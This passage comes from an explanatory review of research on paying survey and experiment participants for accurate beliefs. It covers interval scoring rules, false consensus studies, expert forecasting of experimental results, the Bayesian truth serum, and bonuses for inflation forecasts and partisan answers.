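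If participants have never seen the payment formula, its mathematics can't be what makes them honest. They may trust the researcher's statement, or they may have been honest anyway. Danz and colleagues call it "jarring" to hide how a payment works when its purpose is to guide people's choices. Their experiment can't show what the hidden payment achieved, because no group answered without a chance to win the $8 prize.

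Results from a group that received a short description in words partly answer the objection. These participants learned that the computer would draw two random numbers. If the urn was red, they won if their answer was above the smaller number. If it was blue, they won if their answer was below the larger one. Anyone who knows some probability can work out the whole rule from this, yet false reports were not significantly more common than with no explanation. Danz and colleagues doubt that many participants did so, because people behaved very differently when they saw the numbers.

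Researchers could instead use a payment rule they don't need to hide. Danz and colleagues suggest simpler questions with a bigger difference in pay between good and bad answers, such as a bonus for a guess close enough to the true population value. This is the fixed bonus discussed earlier, so researchers who want to measure uncertainty would have to ask about it separately, perhaps by having people choose among a few fixed ranges of probability.

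With intervals, the compromise works only if the statement "honest ranges earn the most" is true. It is true when a researcher asks for a 90% interval and converts the full interval score into lottery tickets. It is false when a researcher asks for a range that people are 50% sure of and pays by the most likely interval rule, because a wider range usually earns more on average. The researcher could still truthfully say "narrower correct ranges earn more".

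### Would paid intervals be too wide or too narrow?

Danz and colleagues studied probabilities, so their results don't transfer directly to ranges. But it follows from the formulas that misreporting a range also costs little. With an $8 prize and lottery tickets based on the full interval score, our predictor loses only about 1 cent on average by giving their 80% interval when asked for 90%.

The pull towards the middle of the scale is less likely to carry over to ranges for a group's average. A yes-or-no event has only two outcomes, at opposite ends of the scale, so an answer of 50% pays the same either way. A group's average can fall anywhere on the scale, so if our predictor expects it to be near 60, moving the interval towards 50 only makes a miss more likely. People may still drift towards the middle through anchoring or lack of effort, but they have no reason to do so as a hedge.

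Hedgers would instead give wider ranges, as risk-averse people do. Lottery tickets are meant to prevent this, but the urn experiment suggests some people may treat chances of winning much like cash. If our predictor did so and had the square-root utility described earlier, they would widen their range under the most likely interval rule. With a $1 prize, the extra width would cost them just over 1 cent on average.

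The optimism that Lebreton and colleagues found would have the opposite effect. Suppose the chance to win €1 makes a person 92% sure of an interval that they would otherwise be 90% sure of. To get back to 90%, they would narrow it by about 6%, and if they had been well calibrated before, their hit rate would fall to about 88%. This drop is small compared with the usual shortfall in 90% intervals, but the larger rise in confidence in the memory experiments would matter more.

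The evidence from intervals themselves is mixed. Krawczyk's participants gave wider intervals and scored more hits when paid by a version of the interval score. Bröder and colleagues describe an experiment by Meloy and colleagues (2006) in which paying for accurate 90% intervals made them narrower and greatly reduced the hit rate. Meloy and colleagues found that the paid participants' better mood accounted for the change. The payment rules may also explain the different results, since heavy penalties for misses give people a reason to widen their ranges, unlike a general promise of money for accuracy.

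A version of the urn experiment could separate these effects. The researcher could show participants 100 balls with numbers on them, say that the computer will draw one, and pay for a range that contains its number. Everyone would know the probabilities, so the researcher could calculate the best range exactly. Hedging would be the more likely explanation if seeing the payment for every possible width made people's ranges wider than the best range, while optimism would be more likely if the prospect of a prize made them narrower even without those details.

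## Studies of beliefs about other people: predicting what a group answers or does

People who predict a group's behaviour don't have known probabilities to work from, as they would in an experiment with an urn. They often start from what they would do themselves, and in a small group they can influence the average they are predicting. Most studies pay for a single best guess, so they can show how accurate paid guesses are but rarely show whether people know how far off they might be.

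### Guessing what other players contribute

Economists often study cooperation with a public goods game. Each player decides how much of their starting money to put into a common pot, and the experimenter increases the pot and shares it equally. In a typical version, four players have 20 tokens each and the pot grows by 60%. Each token a player contributes then earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the player. Many people contribute if they expect the others to, so researchers want to know how much players expect the others to contribute on average.

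Gächter and Renner (2010), in *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments*, compared repeated games in which players made paid predictions, unpaid predictions or none. Paid predictions were significantly more accurate than unpaid ones. But players who made paid predictions tended to contribute more than those in the other two conditions, so paying for predictions seems to have changed the behaviour that the predictions were meant to help explain.

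This makes the gain in accuracy harder to interpret. Players can encourage each other by contributing steadily, and steady contributions are also easier to predict. If the bonus gave players another reason to keep contributions stable, some of the extra accuracy may have come from an easier task rather than more careful thought. A researcher could check this by asking outsiders, some paid and some unpaid, to predict the same groups' contributions.

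Gächter and Renner also found a slightly steeper relationship between predictions and contributions when players were paid for their predictions. More careful answers would have this effect. Suppose players' real expectations have a standard deviation of 4 tokens, and carelessness adds random errors with a standard deviation of 2. A researcher who compares contributions with the stated predictions will estimate a slope that is only 80% of the true one. If payment halves the standard deviation of the errors, the estimate rises to 94%. Unpaid predictions could therefore lead researchers to underestimate how much people's cooperation depends on what they expect of others.

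### How much one's own choice should count

In 1977, Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a board with the word "Repent" on it. Those who agreed thought that 63.5% of their peers would also agree, while those who refused thought that 23.3% would. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. Engelmann and Strobel (2004) report in *The False Consensus Effect* that a 1985 review by Mullen and colleagues listed 115 studies that found it.

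The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected that such a gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because one's own choice is evidence about other people. Suppose someone has no idea what share of students would wear the board and considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. Under the standard rule for updating probabilities, they should expect 67% if they would wear it themselves and 33% if they wouldn't. Reasonable people's estimates can therefore differ by 33 points, close to the 40 points in the experiment.

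The gap should shrink quickly as people learn more about the group. If a person's other knowledge is worth as much as having seen n people choose, the gap should be 1/(n + 1). A person with no idea counts as n = 2, and someone whose knowledge is worth ten observations should show a gap of only 9 points. The students must have known something about their peers, so 40 points was probably too much, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

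Engelmann and Strobel therefore use a stricter definition, under which a consensus effect is false only if people give their own choice more weight than that of a randomly selected person from the same group. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given* (2001), they tested this with sessions of sixteen people who made simple choices, such as whether to take their payment now or wait a month for 10% more. In half of the rounds, participants saw what four others had chosen and then earned money for predicting the choices of the remaining eleven. They gave their own choice too little weight compared with the four choices they saw, which is the opposite of a false consensus effect.

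### Information that people have to work out

The 2004 experiment tested whether this result depends on how easily people can see the others' choices. Students in groups of four started with €10 each and decided whether to request a lottery for their whole group. Each lottery took €2 from every member and gave €10 to one of them at random. The students then predicted how many of the twelve people in the other three groups had requested a lottery. An exactly correct prediction earned €15, more than the average participant's total earnings.

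Some students first learned how many people in their own group had requested a lottery. Others saw only their own payoff, but could work out the number from it. For example, a student who had requested a lottery and received €16 could infer that the group had played two lotteries and won one. In a third version, students guessed what the other three members had chosen before learning the answer, and could earn €5 for their guess.

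All four members of a group had the same information about the same four choices. If they used it equally, those who had requested a lottery and those who hadn't should have given the same estimate on average. The table shows results for groups whose members had made different choices, except in the last two columns, which cover everyone.

| What students saw before predicting | Groups in which those who requested a lottery gave higher estimates | Average gap, out of twelve people | Exactly correct guesses | Average error |
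|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of requests in their group | 1 of 9 | −1.5 | 6 of 48 | 3.08 |
| The same, after an earlier guess | 1 of 6 | −1.2 | 3 of 32 | 2.72 |
| Only their own payoff | 10 of 10 | +3.7 | 10 of 48 | 2.71 |

When students had to work out the others' choices, they relied heavily on their own. They spent 59 seconds on the prediction on average, compared with 77 seconds for those who saw the number of requests, so they don't seem to have tried hard. Engelmann and Strobel think most of them never realised that their payoff contained useful information. A €15 prize was not enough to make them look for it.

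Neither experiment had an unpaid group, so the title of the 2001 paper attributes more to money than the evidence can support. The third version suggests that payment alone isn't enough. Students earned money for accuracy, yet the ordinary consensus effect was as clear as in unpaid research. Before they learned what their group had done, 21 of the 23 who had requested a lottery thought that at least two of the other three members had too. Of the nine who hadn't requested one, six thought that at most one other member had.

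More surprisingly, the students who used the information properly did not predict better. Four people are a very small sample. Overall, 61% of students requested a lottery, and someone who tripled the number of requests in their own group would miss by about 2.7 people on average, compared with about 1.4 for someone who always guessed seven. Engelmann and Strobel suggest that the students who saw the number gave it too much weight.

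None of these students stated how sure they were. If they had given intervals, relying too much on their own choice would have shifted the intervals without necessarily changing their width. Suppose a predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 8 points and their 90% intervals are the right width. Moving each interval 8 points towards the predictor's own answer cuts the hit rate to about 74%. A researcher who saw only the hit rate would mistake this error in the intervals' position for overprecision.

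### Misjudged public opinion

Few studies of how people misjudge public opinion randomly vary whether a guess earns money. An early example is a survey experiment by Heijden and colleagues, apparently the one reported in *Opinions on the Tax Deductibility of Mortgages*. According to Engelmann and Strobel's summary, people's guesses about others' opinions showed a clear consensus effect, which fell significantly when the survey provided arguments about the issue and paid for accuracy. But the guesses became less accurate with payment.

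These results can be consistent, because a moderate consensus effect sometimes makes guesses more accurate. Suppose 70% of the public support a policy and everyone would guess 50% if they ignored their own view. If supporters raise their guess to 60% and opponents lower theirs to 40%, the average error falls from 20 points to 16, because most people are supporters and their guesses move in the right direction. A bonus that leads people to set aside their own opinion could therefore remove useful information along with the bias.

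This is only one possible explanation, and the survey can't show whether people had given their own opinion too much weight. It does show why a smaller gap between supporters' and opponents' guesses isn't enough to prove that payment worked. The guesses also have to be closer to the actual result.

### Forecasting average effort in fifteen experiments

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, studied predictions about much larger groups. Nearly 10,000 workers on Mechanical Turk spent ten minutes pressing two keys in turn, earning a point for each pair. There were eighteen conditions, with about 550 people in each. Some workers earned money for themselves, some for charity, and others only read a motivating message. Forecasters saw the average score in three conditions and predicted it in the other fifteen.

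DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters included 208 academic experts. Five people picked at random would each receive $1,000 minus 1/200 of the average squared error of their forecasts. Schlag and colleagues explain that a risk-neutral person does best under such a rule by stating the mean of their belief distribution. DellaVigna and Pope avoided giving prizes to the most accurate forecasters because that could have encouraged people to take risks.

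Individual experts missed by 169 points on average. The average of all their forecasts missed by 93 points, or about 5% of the typical score, and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging five forecasts reduced the error to 114 points.

If the experts' errors had been independent, averaging their 208 forecasts would have cut the error from 169 points to about 12. Averaging cut it only to 93, mostly because many experts made the same mistakes, such as misjudging how hard people would work for very low pay. Because people share mistakes like these, many people's intervals for a single average are a weak test of overprecision.

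Experts were more accurate than MBA students and much more accurate than online workers, who missed by about 100 points more. But the online workers were as good at ranking the conditions. When DellaVigna and Pope ranked the conditions by each group's average forecast, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.95 for the online workers and 0.83 for the experts. The online workers mainly erred by guessing too low overall, perhaps because each slider started on the left. Intervals set with sliders could be wrong for the same reason, even if people have a good idea of how groups differ.

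### Ten times the incentive, with no gain in accuracy

DellaVigna and Pope also tested whether a stronger incentive improves forecasts. About 500 online workers had a small chance of winning up to $100, depending on their accuracy. Another 258 each received up to $5, calculated as $5 minus the average squared error divided by 20,000, and their instructions emphasised the bonus more. The second payment scheme made no difference to accuracy.

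The new bonus increased the incentive substantially. Reducing the typical error from 300 points to 200 would have raised expected earnings by $2.50 with the new bonus, compared with about 25 cents if five of the 500 workers won prizes. DellaVigna and Pope conclude that lack of effort wasn't a major cause of the workers' errors.

One reason for caution is that the $5 bonus falls to zero once the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) reaches 316 points. Using a statistical model of the forecasts, DellaVigna and Pope estimated that about two thirds of online workers belonged to a less accurate type. This type's forecasts were about 193 points too low on average, with a further random error of about 358 points, for a typical error of around 400. Unless the bonus could become negative, such a worker could cut their errors by a fifth without earning any more. The experiment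 also compared a larger incentive with a smaller one, so it doesn't show how unpaid workers would have done.

Selecting good forecasters improved accuracy more than raising their pay did. One of the fifteen conditions was a piece rate of 4 cents per 100 points, and forecasters could estimate its result fairly well from the three results they had seen. An online worker whose forecast for this condition was 100 points closer to the actual result was, on average, 31 points more accurate on the other conditions. DellaVigna and Pope combined this measure with others, such as confidence and time spent, to select a fifth of the online workers. Individually, these workers were nearly as accurate as the experts.

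### Experts who knew how often they would be close

After making their fifteen forecasts, people estimated how many were within 100 points of the true average. The experts said about six, which was right on average. The football fans described earlier, by contrast, greatly overestimated their chances of being close.

The answer is enough to estimate an interval. Six out of fifteen is 40%, which implies a standard deviation of about 190 points if an expert's belief about each average is bell-shaped. The expert's 90% intervals would then be about 630 points wide, on a slider that ran from 1,000 to 2,500. This calculation treats all fifteen forecasts as equally uncertain, so it can't show whether the experts knew which ones were doubtful.

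The experts may have done well partly because the three known results gave them a good sense of the scale. The question also asked for a count of successes, which seems to make people more realistic, as it did in the earlier experiments that asked people to count their own hits. Among PhD students, MBA students and online workers, those who expected to get more forecasts right were generally more accurate, but this relationship was weaker among the experts. The experts judged their uncertainty better as a group than their individual answers might suggest.

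### Officials who expected people to walk for charity

*Scaling Charitable Incentives* tests people who might use the results in their work. The researchers ran a one-week field experiment with 808 people in the Tokyo and Osaka areas. Some walkers were paid 10 yen per 1,000 steps, and others earned the same amount for disaster relief. The cash raised the average by about 1,000 steps a day, but the donations had no statistically significant effect.

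In a separate survey, 1,200 local government officials and 1,200 company employees were told that the average with cash was 6,740 steps, and then predicted the average with donations. A guess within 5% of the true average, 5,905, could win 500 yen.

| | Officials | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 6,876 | 6,926 |
| Median guess | 6,300 | 6,200 |
| Guesses within 5% of the truth | 27.2% | 23.3% |
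| Guesses above the average with cash | 40.2% | 36.5% |

*Scaling Charitable Incentives* emphasises that the average guess was about 1,000 steps too high. The median guesses were only 300 to 400 steps too high, and a smaller number of very high guesses pulled up the average. Still, more than a third of respondents expected donations to work better than cash.

Officials and employees were much further off about which incentive walkers would choose. Only 18.8% of walkers who had a choice preferred the donation, but officials predicted 55% on average and employees 54%. Many respondents may have based their predictions on what they would choose themselves (a consensus effect). In another part of the survey, respondents valued a donation programme about as much as a cash programme with the same results. But they were choosing a programme for their organisation, not a reward for their own walking,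 so this evidence is indirect.

The reward gave people little reason to think hard about this second question. A winning guess had to be within 5% of the right answer, 18.8%, which meant between 17.9% and 19.8%. Someone whose belief was centred on the right answer, with a standard deviation of 8 points, would have had only a 9% chance of winning. The winning range for steps was almost 600 steps wide. A tolerance in percentage points would have suited the second question better.

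Because everyone could win a bonus, the survey can't show whether money improved the guesses. It also didn't ask people how sure they were. A success rate of about 25% wouldn't indicate overconfidence if respondents thought they had only a one in four chance of being close enough. If each person's belief followed a bell curve, that chance would correspond to a standard deviation of about 930 steps. Adding the question "How likely is your guess to be within 5%?" would have shown whether the people who guessed wrong knew they might be wrong.

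### Which people, and which answers?

Group averages are useful to ask about because the researcher knows the true value as soon as the survey or experiment ends. But there are many possible averages, so respondents need to know which one determines their bonus.

The step-count average excluded people who had walked more than 12,000 steps a day before the experiment and people with missing data. DellaVigna and Pope kept 9,861 of their original 12,838 workers. A forecaster who imagines everyone who took part may have a reasonable belief, but about a different group from the one that was averaged. Known results from other conditions reduce this problem because the same exclusions affected them, but surveys that ask about "the average respondent" usually don't provide such results.

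Predictions are also scored against what people report, which may differ from what they think or do. Suppose a respondent believes that 30% of a group cheat on their taxes but that only half of the cheats will admit it. If the bonus depends on the survey result, the respondent should predict 15%. A researcher who reads this as a belief about actual cheating will understate that belief by half. The question should therefore ask "What percentage will answer yes?" rather than "What percentage cheat?"

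### Small groups, large groups and the temptation to help a prediction along

In a small group, a person who predicts an average that includes their own answer can change that answer to bring the average closer to their prediction. In a group of four answering on a scale from 0 to 100, one person can move the average by up to 25 points.

Group size also affects how wide an honest interval should be. The table assumes that individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 and that the researcher draws the group at random from a large population. One column is for someone who knows the population's mean exactly, and the other is for someone whose uncertainty about it has a standard deviation of 8.

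| People in the group | Largest effect of one answer | Honest 90% width if the population mean is known | Honest 90% width with uncertainty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 points | 41.1 | 48.8 |
| 12 | 8.3 points | 23.7 | 35.4 |
| 200 | 0.5 points | 5.8 | 27.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 points | 1.8 | 26.4 |

In a group of 2,000, one person gains very little by changing their own answer to shift the average. Suppose the predictor in the running example states their best interval under the most likely interval rule, with c at 1/2 and a maximum bonus of $1. Changing their own answer from 0 to 100 would turn a miss into a hit in fewer than one in a thousand cases, and would be worth about a twentieth of a cent. Coordination is a greater danger, because 200 people who agree to answer 100 instead of 50 would raise the average by 5 points.

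In small groups, the usual remedy is to ask only about other people. The die-roll experiment described at the start did this, and the lottery experiment asked about three other groups. Asking only about others doesn't completely solve the problem in repeated games, where a player's contribution in one round can affect what the others do in later rounds.

### Forgetting how steady large averages are

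Many people don't realise how little the average of a large random group varies. A fair coin flipped 1,000 times has about a 95% chance of landing heads between 469 and 531 times. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (2017), Benjamin, Moore and Rabin report that people underestimated the chance of such balanced results in large samples, even when they earned money for accuracy. However, the error may be less stable than earlier studies suggested.

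When someone predicts a survey result, the effect of this error depends on how well they know the population. If the person in the last column treats 2,000 people as though they were ten, their 90% interval grows from 26.4 to 37 points, which is 40% too wide. Someone who knows the population's mean to within a standard deviation of 1 point should give an interval only 3.8 points wide, but the same mistake would widen it to about 26 points, roughly seven times too wide.

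This mistake makes intervals too wide, the opposite of overprecision. A person who underestimates their own ignorance about a group but overestimates the effect of chance could therefore give an interval of about the right width. To separate the two errors, a researcher could tell respondents, at random, that the survey has either 20 or 2,000 participants. Intervals should be wider for the smaller group, and how much wider would show how well people understand the effect of group size.

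### Paying for predictions to encourage honest answers

Researchers can check a prediction against the survey result, but they usually can't check whether each respondent answered honestly about themselves. One simple way to reward answers that can't be checked is to pay two people if their answers match. The weakness is that people earn the most by giving the answer they expect from the other person. Lehmann (2025) illustrates this in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* with two people labelling a picture of an Iberian lynx. Someone who recognises the exact species should still write "lynx", because the other person probably won't know it.

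The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec introduced in 2004, uses predictions to avoid this problem. Respondents answer a question and also predict what share of the group will give each answer. Their payment has two parts:

- For their own answer, they receive the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share. (The rule uses the geometric average.)
- For their prediction, they receive a score under a proper rule, which is highest when the predicted shares match the actual ones.

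Suppose 40% of people answered "yes" but the average prediction was 30%. "Yes" was more common than people expected, so everyone who gave that answer scores ln(40/30), or 0.29. If the average prediction for "no" was 70%, those who answered "no" score ln(60/70), or −0.15.

The method relies on the reasoning Dawes used to defend the consensus effect. People who think "yes" should treat their own view as evidence and expect "yes" to be more common than others predict, so they expect a truthful answer to score best. This holds only if everyone else answers honestly, the group is large and people start from similar background beliefs. People predict each share as a single figure, not a range, so the method doesn't directly measure how uncertain they are about it.

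Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can verify and found limited and generally weak evidence that they work. Most of the methods are so complex that respondents can't see how their answers affect their pay. Lehmann also argues that researchers who can observe the truth should pay for accuracy directly, since honesty then doesn't depend on what other respondents do. Researchers can observe a survey's average, so they can pay directly for accurate predictions of it and need something like the truth serum only for people's answers about themselves.

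A simpler method is to pay people to match the forecasts of a knowledgeable group. Some surveys do something similar for inflation, paying for guesses close to experts' average forecast. Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 online participants and ten forecasting tasks. Some participants had no incentive for accuracy, while others could earn more by predicting the answers of people with a strong forecasting record. The second group's forecasts were significantly more accurate. However, this is weak evidence of how well ordinary groups predict each other, because participants may have assumed that such skilled forecasters would be close to the truth.

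The truth serum also gives people less reason to be honest when they already know a lot about the group. A person with no other information should expect "yes" to be 33 percentage points more common if they think "yes" themselves than if they think "no". If they have just read a poll of 1,000 people from the same population, their own view should change their prediction by only about 0.1 percentage points, so a false answer barely lowers their expected reward.

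## Surveys of the general public: more careful answers, or answers shaped by the bonus?

Central banks want to know what inflation households expect, but most surveys pay respondents a fixed fee. Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, tested whether a bonus for accuracy would change these forecasts. With the bonus, the average forecast fell by more than half, which they attribute to greater attention and effort. But both of their payment formulas can also reward people for leaving out part of what they believe.

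### Four groups with the same expected pay

In September 2024, 1,000 US residents on the online platform Prolific forecast inflation over the next year as a single number. They then saw the latest forecasts from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and gave an updated forecast by spreading probability over ten bins, such as 2% to 4%. Everyone received $2 straight away and a second payment a year later. Drobot and colleagues randomly assigned 250 people to each of four groups:

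| Group | Second payment |
|---|---|
| Flat | A fixed $4 |
| Prior | $10 for a perfect first forecast, halved for each percentage point of error |
| Post | $10 times the probability placed on the correct bin |
| Both | One of these two bonuses, chosen at random |

They set the bonuses so that a typical forecaster could also expect about $4, so differences between the groups should come from what the payment depended on, not its size. The table compares first forecasts from people who could earn a bonus for them with first forecasts from people who couldn't.

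| First forecast | No bonus (Flat and Post) | Bonus (Prior and Both) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Median | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Standard deviation | 23.78 | 16.98 |
| Share giving a whole number | 91% | 77% |

With the bonus, the mean was close to the 2.1% that professional forecasters expected. The Post group, whose bonus depended only on the later question, averaged 6.75% on this one, so a bonus elsewhere in the survey wasn't enough to bring the mean close to the professionals' figure.

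A few extreme answers could explain much of the fall in the mean. If 7% of people switched from 50% to 2%, the mean would drop by 3.4 points and the median would hardly move. The actual difference in medians was not significant. Drobot and colleagues show that the two sets of forecasts also differ in the middle of the distribution, but some of that difference could come from people answering 2.5% instead of rounding to 3%.

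The best evidence of extra care comes from a question that carried no bonus, so strategic reporting can't easily explain the improvement. Respondents estimated inflation over the past year, and compared with the Flat group, the average error was about 9 points smaller in the Both group and 11 points smaller in the Prior group. Among women, the median error was 9.8 points without a bonus for the forecast and 2.8 with one. People also spent longer on the survey, by about one minute in the Prior group and nearly two in the Both group.

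Drobot and colleagues also conclude that the bonus closes a well-known gender gap. Women's forecasts were 7.0 points higher than men's in the Flat group and 2.8 points higher in the Prior group, where the gap was no longer significant. But this 4.2-point reduction has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could be due to chance. Without adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, the gap shrinks from 9.4 points to 1.1, a significant reduction. The gender gap was not among the primary outcomes in the study's registration (Drobot 2025, *Incentives in Macroeconomics*), so the result needs replication.

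### Does halving the bonus elicit the median?

Drobot and colleagues state that the bonus for the first forecast elicits the median of a person's belief if the person is risk-neutral. This is true of a bonus that falls by the same amount for each point of error, because the penalties for guessing too high and too low are then equal.

With halving, by contrast, each additional point of error costs less than the one before. Being off by one point instead of zero costs $5, while being off by eleven points instead of ten costs half a cent. People should therefore try to be exactly or nearly right, and ignore how far off they might otherwise be.

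For example, someone might think there is a 40% chance that inflation will be 2%, a 25% chance of 5% and a 35% chance of 10%. Their median is 5%. The table shows what they would expect to earn under the halving rule and under a rule that starts at $10 and deducts $1 for each point of error.

| Forecast | Halving rule | $1 off per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4.33 | $6.45 |
| 5% (the median) | $3.11 | $7.05 |
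| 10% | $3.59 | $5.55 |

The bonus could lower forecasts even if nobody thought any harder. As Drobot and colleagues say, the best forecast under the halving rule is the median when beliefs are symmetric with one peak. But many households may think that inflation will probably be low and could be very high. Suppose someone is sure that inflation will be at least 2%, considers each higher rate steadily less likely, and expects 7% on average. If the probabilities decline exponentially, the median is 5.5%, but the forecast with the highest expected bonus is 3.6%.

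### A bonus for the probability on the correct bin

For the updated forecast, Drobot and colleagues acknowledge that an honest answer doesn't always pay best. A respondent earns 10 cents for each percentage point of probability placed in the correct bin, so a risk-neutral respondent should put every point in the bin they consider most likely.

Suppose a respondent believes there is a 50% chance that inflation will be between 2% and 4%, a 30% chance of 4–8% and a 20% chance of 8–12%. The table compares the honest answer with the answers that are best for the respondent under the bonus. The risk-averse respondent has the square-root utility used earlier, and the means use the midpoint of each bin.

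| Answer | 2–4% | 4–8% | 8–12% | Mean forecast | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 30% | 20% | 5.3% | $3.80 |
| Best if risk-averse | 66% | 24% | 11% | 4.4% | $4.21 |
| Best if risk-neutral | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | $5.00 |

Risk aversion reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. A researcher who took the last row at face value would conclude that the respondent was certain.

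In the experiment, people offered a bonus for this question put more weight on the bin containing the Fed's forecast. We can't tell from the published averages whether they were more convinced or were responding to the bonus formula. An average weight of 40% could mean that everyone put 40% there, or that 40% of people put all their weight there. Counting the people who used a single bin would help distinguish these cases.

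### What the tripled learning rate measures

The same formula complicates the claim that the bonus roughly tripled learning. Drobot and colleagues measure how far people's forecasts moved for each percentage point between their first forecast and the Fed's. The figure was 0.938 in the Flat group, but it was 0.910 even in a March 2025 follow-up survey whose respondents never saw a Fed forecast.

Most of this movement comes from the change of format. Someone who first types 50% has to choose from bins the second time, and the researchers count the highest bin as 12%. The Fed's forecast therefore added only 0.028 in the Flat group. The Post group's figure was 1.000, which is 0.090 above the follow-up survey, about three times the increase in the Flat group.

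That ratio is very uncertain because 0.028 has a standard error of about 0.013. The bonus may have less than doubled the effect of the Fed's forecast, or far more than tripled it. The comparison also involves different people surveyed six months apart.

The formula would also produce 1.000 if everyone put all their probability in the 2–4% bin. Every updated forecast would then be 3%, whatever the person had said before, and it would look like complete learning to a researcher. In the three-bin example, someone whose first forecast was 10% moves by 4.7 points if they answer honestly and by 7 points if they follow the bonus, although they learned the same amount either way. The actual average updated forecast was about 2.6% in the Flat group and 2.8% in the Post group, and the difference was not significant.

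### Testing the case for simple bonuses

Drobot and colleagues argue that their formulas are easy to understand, and cite evidence that detailed explanations of complex rules can make reports less truthful. A comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, described in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, supports part of this argument. They tested complex proper rules against simple unpaid questions online, and the rules' theoretical advantages did not always lead to better data.

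That is a reason to keep the bonus simple, but it doesn't justify an improper one. Taking $1 off for each point of error is at least as easy to explain as repeated halving. If the bonus can't fall below zero, the best forecast in the example of steadily declining probabilities is 5.1%, much closer to the median of 5.5%. The multiple predictions that Eyting and Schmidt tested also use linear penalties and can replace the bins.

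A companion study by Drobot and others found that the simple bonuses produced more consistent forecasts than complex proper ones. In the follow-up survey, people's single-number forecasts differed from the mean of their bins by an average of 3.6 points with the bonuses and 9.8 points without. Greater care could explain this, but both formulas draw answers towards the most likely values, so the two answers could agree while leaving out the same unlikely but serious possibilities.

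The other defence of the bonus is that paid forecasts better predict behaviour. The follow-up asked 514 people how much they expected their household spending to change, but didn't measure what they actually spent. Each extra point of expected inflation went with 0.22 points of extra planned spending in the bonus group and 0.11 points in the Flat group. Only the bonus group's figure differs significantly from zero, and only at the lenient 10% level. The difference between the groups is 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.14, so the data don't show that the bonus strengthened the link.

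### Why other surveys found less

Earlier evidence suggests that unpaid forecasts contain real information. In *Inflation expectations and behavior*, Armantier, Bruine de Bruin and Topa (2015) compared people's unpaid forecasts with their choices in an investment experiment with real money. The two were correlated, and most respondents acted on their forecasts in ways that fit economic theory. Respondents whose choices didn't fit the theory tended to have less education and weaker number skills.

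This doesn't contradict a large effect of payment. If everyone overstated their inflation forecast by 3 percentage points, the correlation with their investments would be the same. A correlation can show that people who report higher inflation expect more of it, without showing that the level they report is right.

According to Drobot and colleagues, payment made no apparent difference to beliefs about recessions in Roth and Wohlfart (2020) or to unemployment forecasts in Andre and others (2022). In the second study, payment did move inflation forecasts closer to the experts' and made people take longer to answer. Andre's team reported no overall effect because they tested the unemployment and inflation forecasts together.

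In that experiment, the bonus depended on matching the experts' average forecast. A respondent who expected 8% inflation but thought experts would say 3% had the best chance of earning it by answering 3%. The bonus could therefore move answers towards the experts' forecast without changing what respondents themselves expected. Drobot's team avoided this problem by basing payment on actual inflation.

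The teaching slides *ExpEcon Methods* (Healy, 2025) list studies on both sides. In a 1988 study, payment made people's beliefs more accurate about quantities such as average scores on a business school admissions test. In a 2014 study by Harrison, a flat fee largely removed the differences between paid and unpaid answers. This makes the result from Drobot's team more surprising, because their comparison group also received a flat fee.

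### Paying partisans for correct answers

People may also choose to say something other than what they believe. A Republican who overstates unemployment under a Democratic president may be expressing support for their party rather than reporting a belief. Bullock and colleagues (2015) and Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) showed that paying for correct answers can reduce partisan bias in what people say about political facts. Peterson and Iyengar (2021) found that payment reduced the partisan divide by a third on questions about subjects such as climate change, gun sales and voter fraud.

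In *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) looked for the same effect in inflation forecasts. They used the September 2024 survey and a second wave in March 2025, after the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The table shows mean forecasts, with medians in brackets.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024, no bonus | 2.1% (2.0%) | 7.3% (3.0%) |
| September 2024, bonus | 0.2% (1.9%) | 2.4% (2.0%) |
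| March 2025, no bonus | 14.9% (5.0%) | −1.6% (1.8%) |
| March 2025, bonus | 6.3% (4.0%) | −0.6% (2.0%) |

Rholes and Wabitsch measured the gap across the whole distribution by calculating how far one party's answers would have to move, on average, to match the other's. A comparison of the Flat and Prior groups shows that the bonus reduced this distance by 75% in the first wave and 66% in the second. They conclude that most of the disagreement is "cheap talk", meaning statements that have no consequences for the speaker and that people don't really believe.

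The reversal after the election is good evidence against simple carelessness, because there is no reason for careless errors to reverse when the presidency changes party. It is weaker evidence that people answered insincerely, since they may honestly expect more inflation when the other party governs.

The halving rule would also shrink a sincere disagreement. Imagine that the person who gave a 40% chance to 2% inflation, 25% to 5% and 35% to 10% is a Democrat worried about the new government. They might report their mean, about 5.6%, without a bonus, but should say 2% with one. A researcher would count the difference as cheap talk, although the person's beliefs hadn't changed and they weren't trying to make a political point. Repeating the study with $1 off per point of error would show how much of the 66% to 75% depends on the formula.

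Paying for "correct" answers can also lead people to give the answer they expect to be scored as correct, even if they don't believe it. As in the earlier example of tax cheats, a respondent who thinks the official inflation rate understates how fast prices are rising should still predict the official rate, because the bonus depends on it. Asking about both the official rate and actual prices would show how many people distinguish between them.

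Trying to earn the bonus is different from trying to please the researcher, because someone can ignore the researcher's wishes and still give the answer that earns the money. Wanting to please the researcher seems to have modest effects. When de Quidt and colleagues changed what participants thought the researcher wanted in eleven standard tasks, they estimated effects averaging 0.13 standard deviations.

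### Looking up the answer

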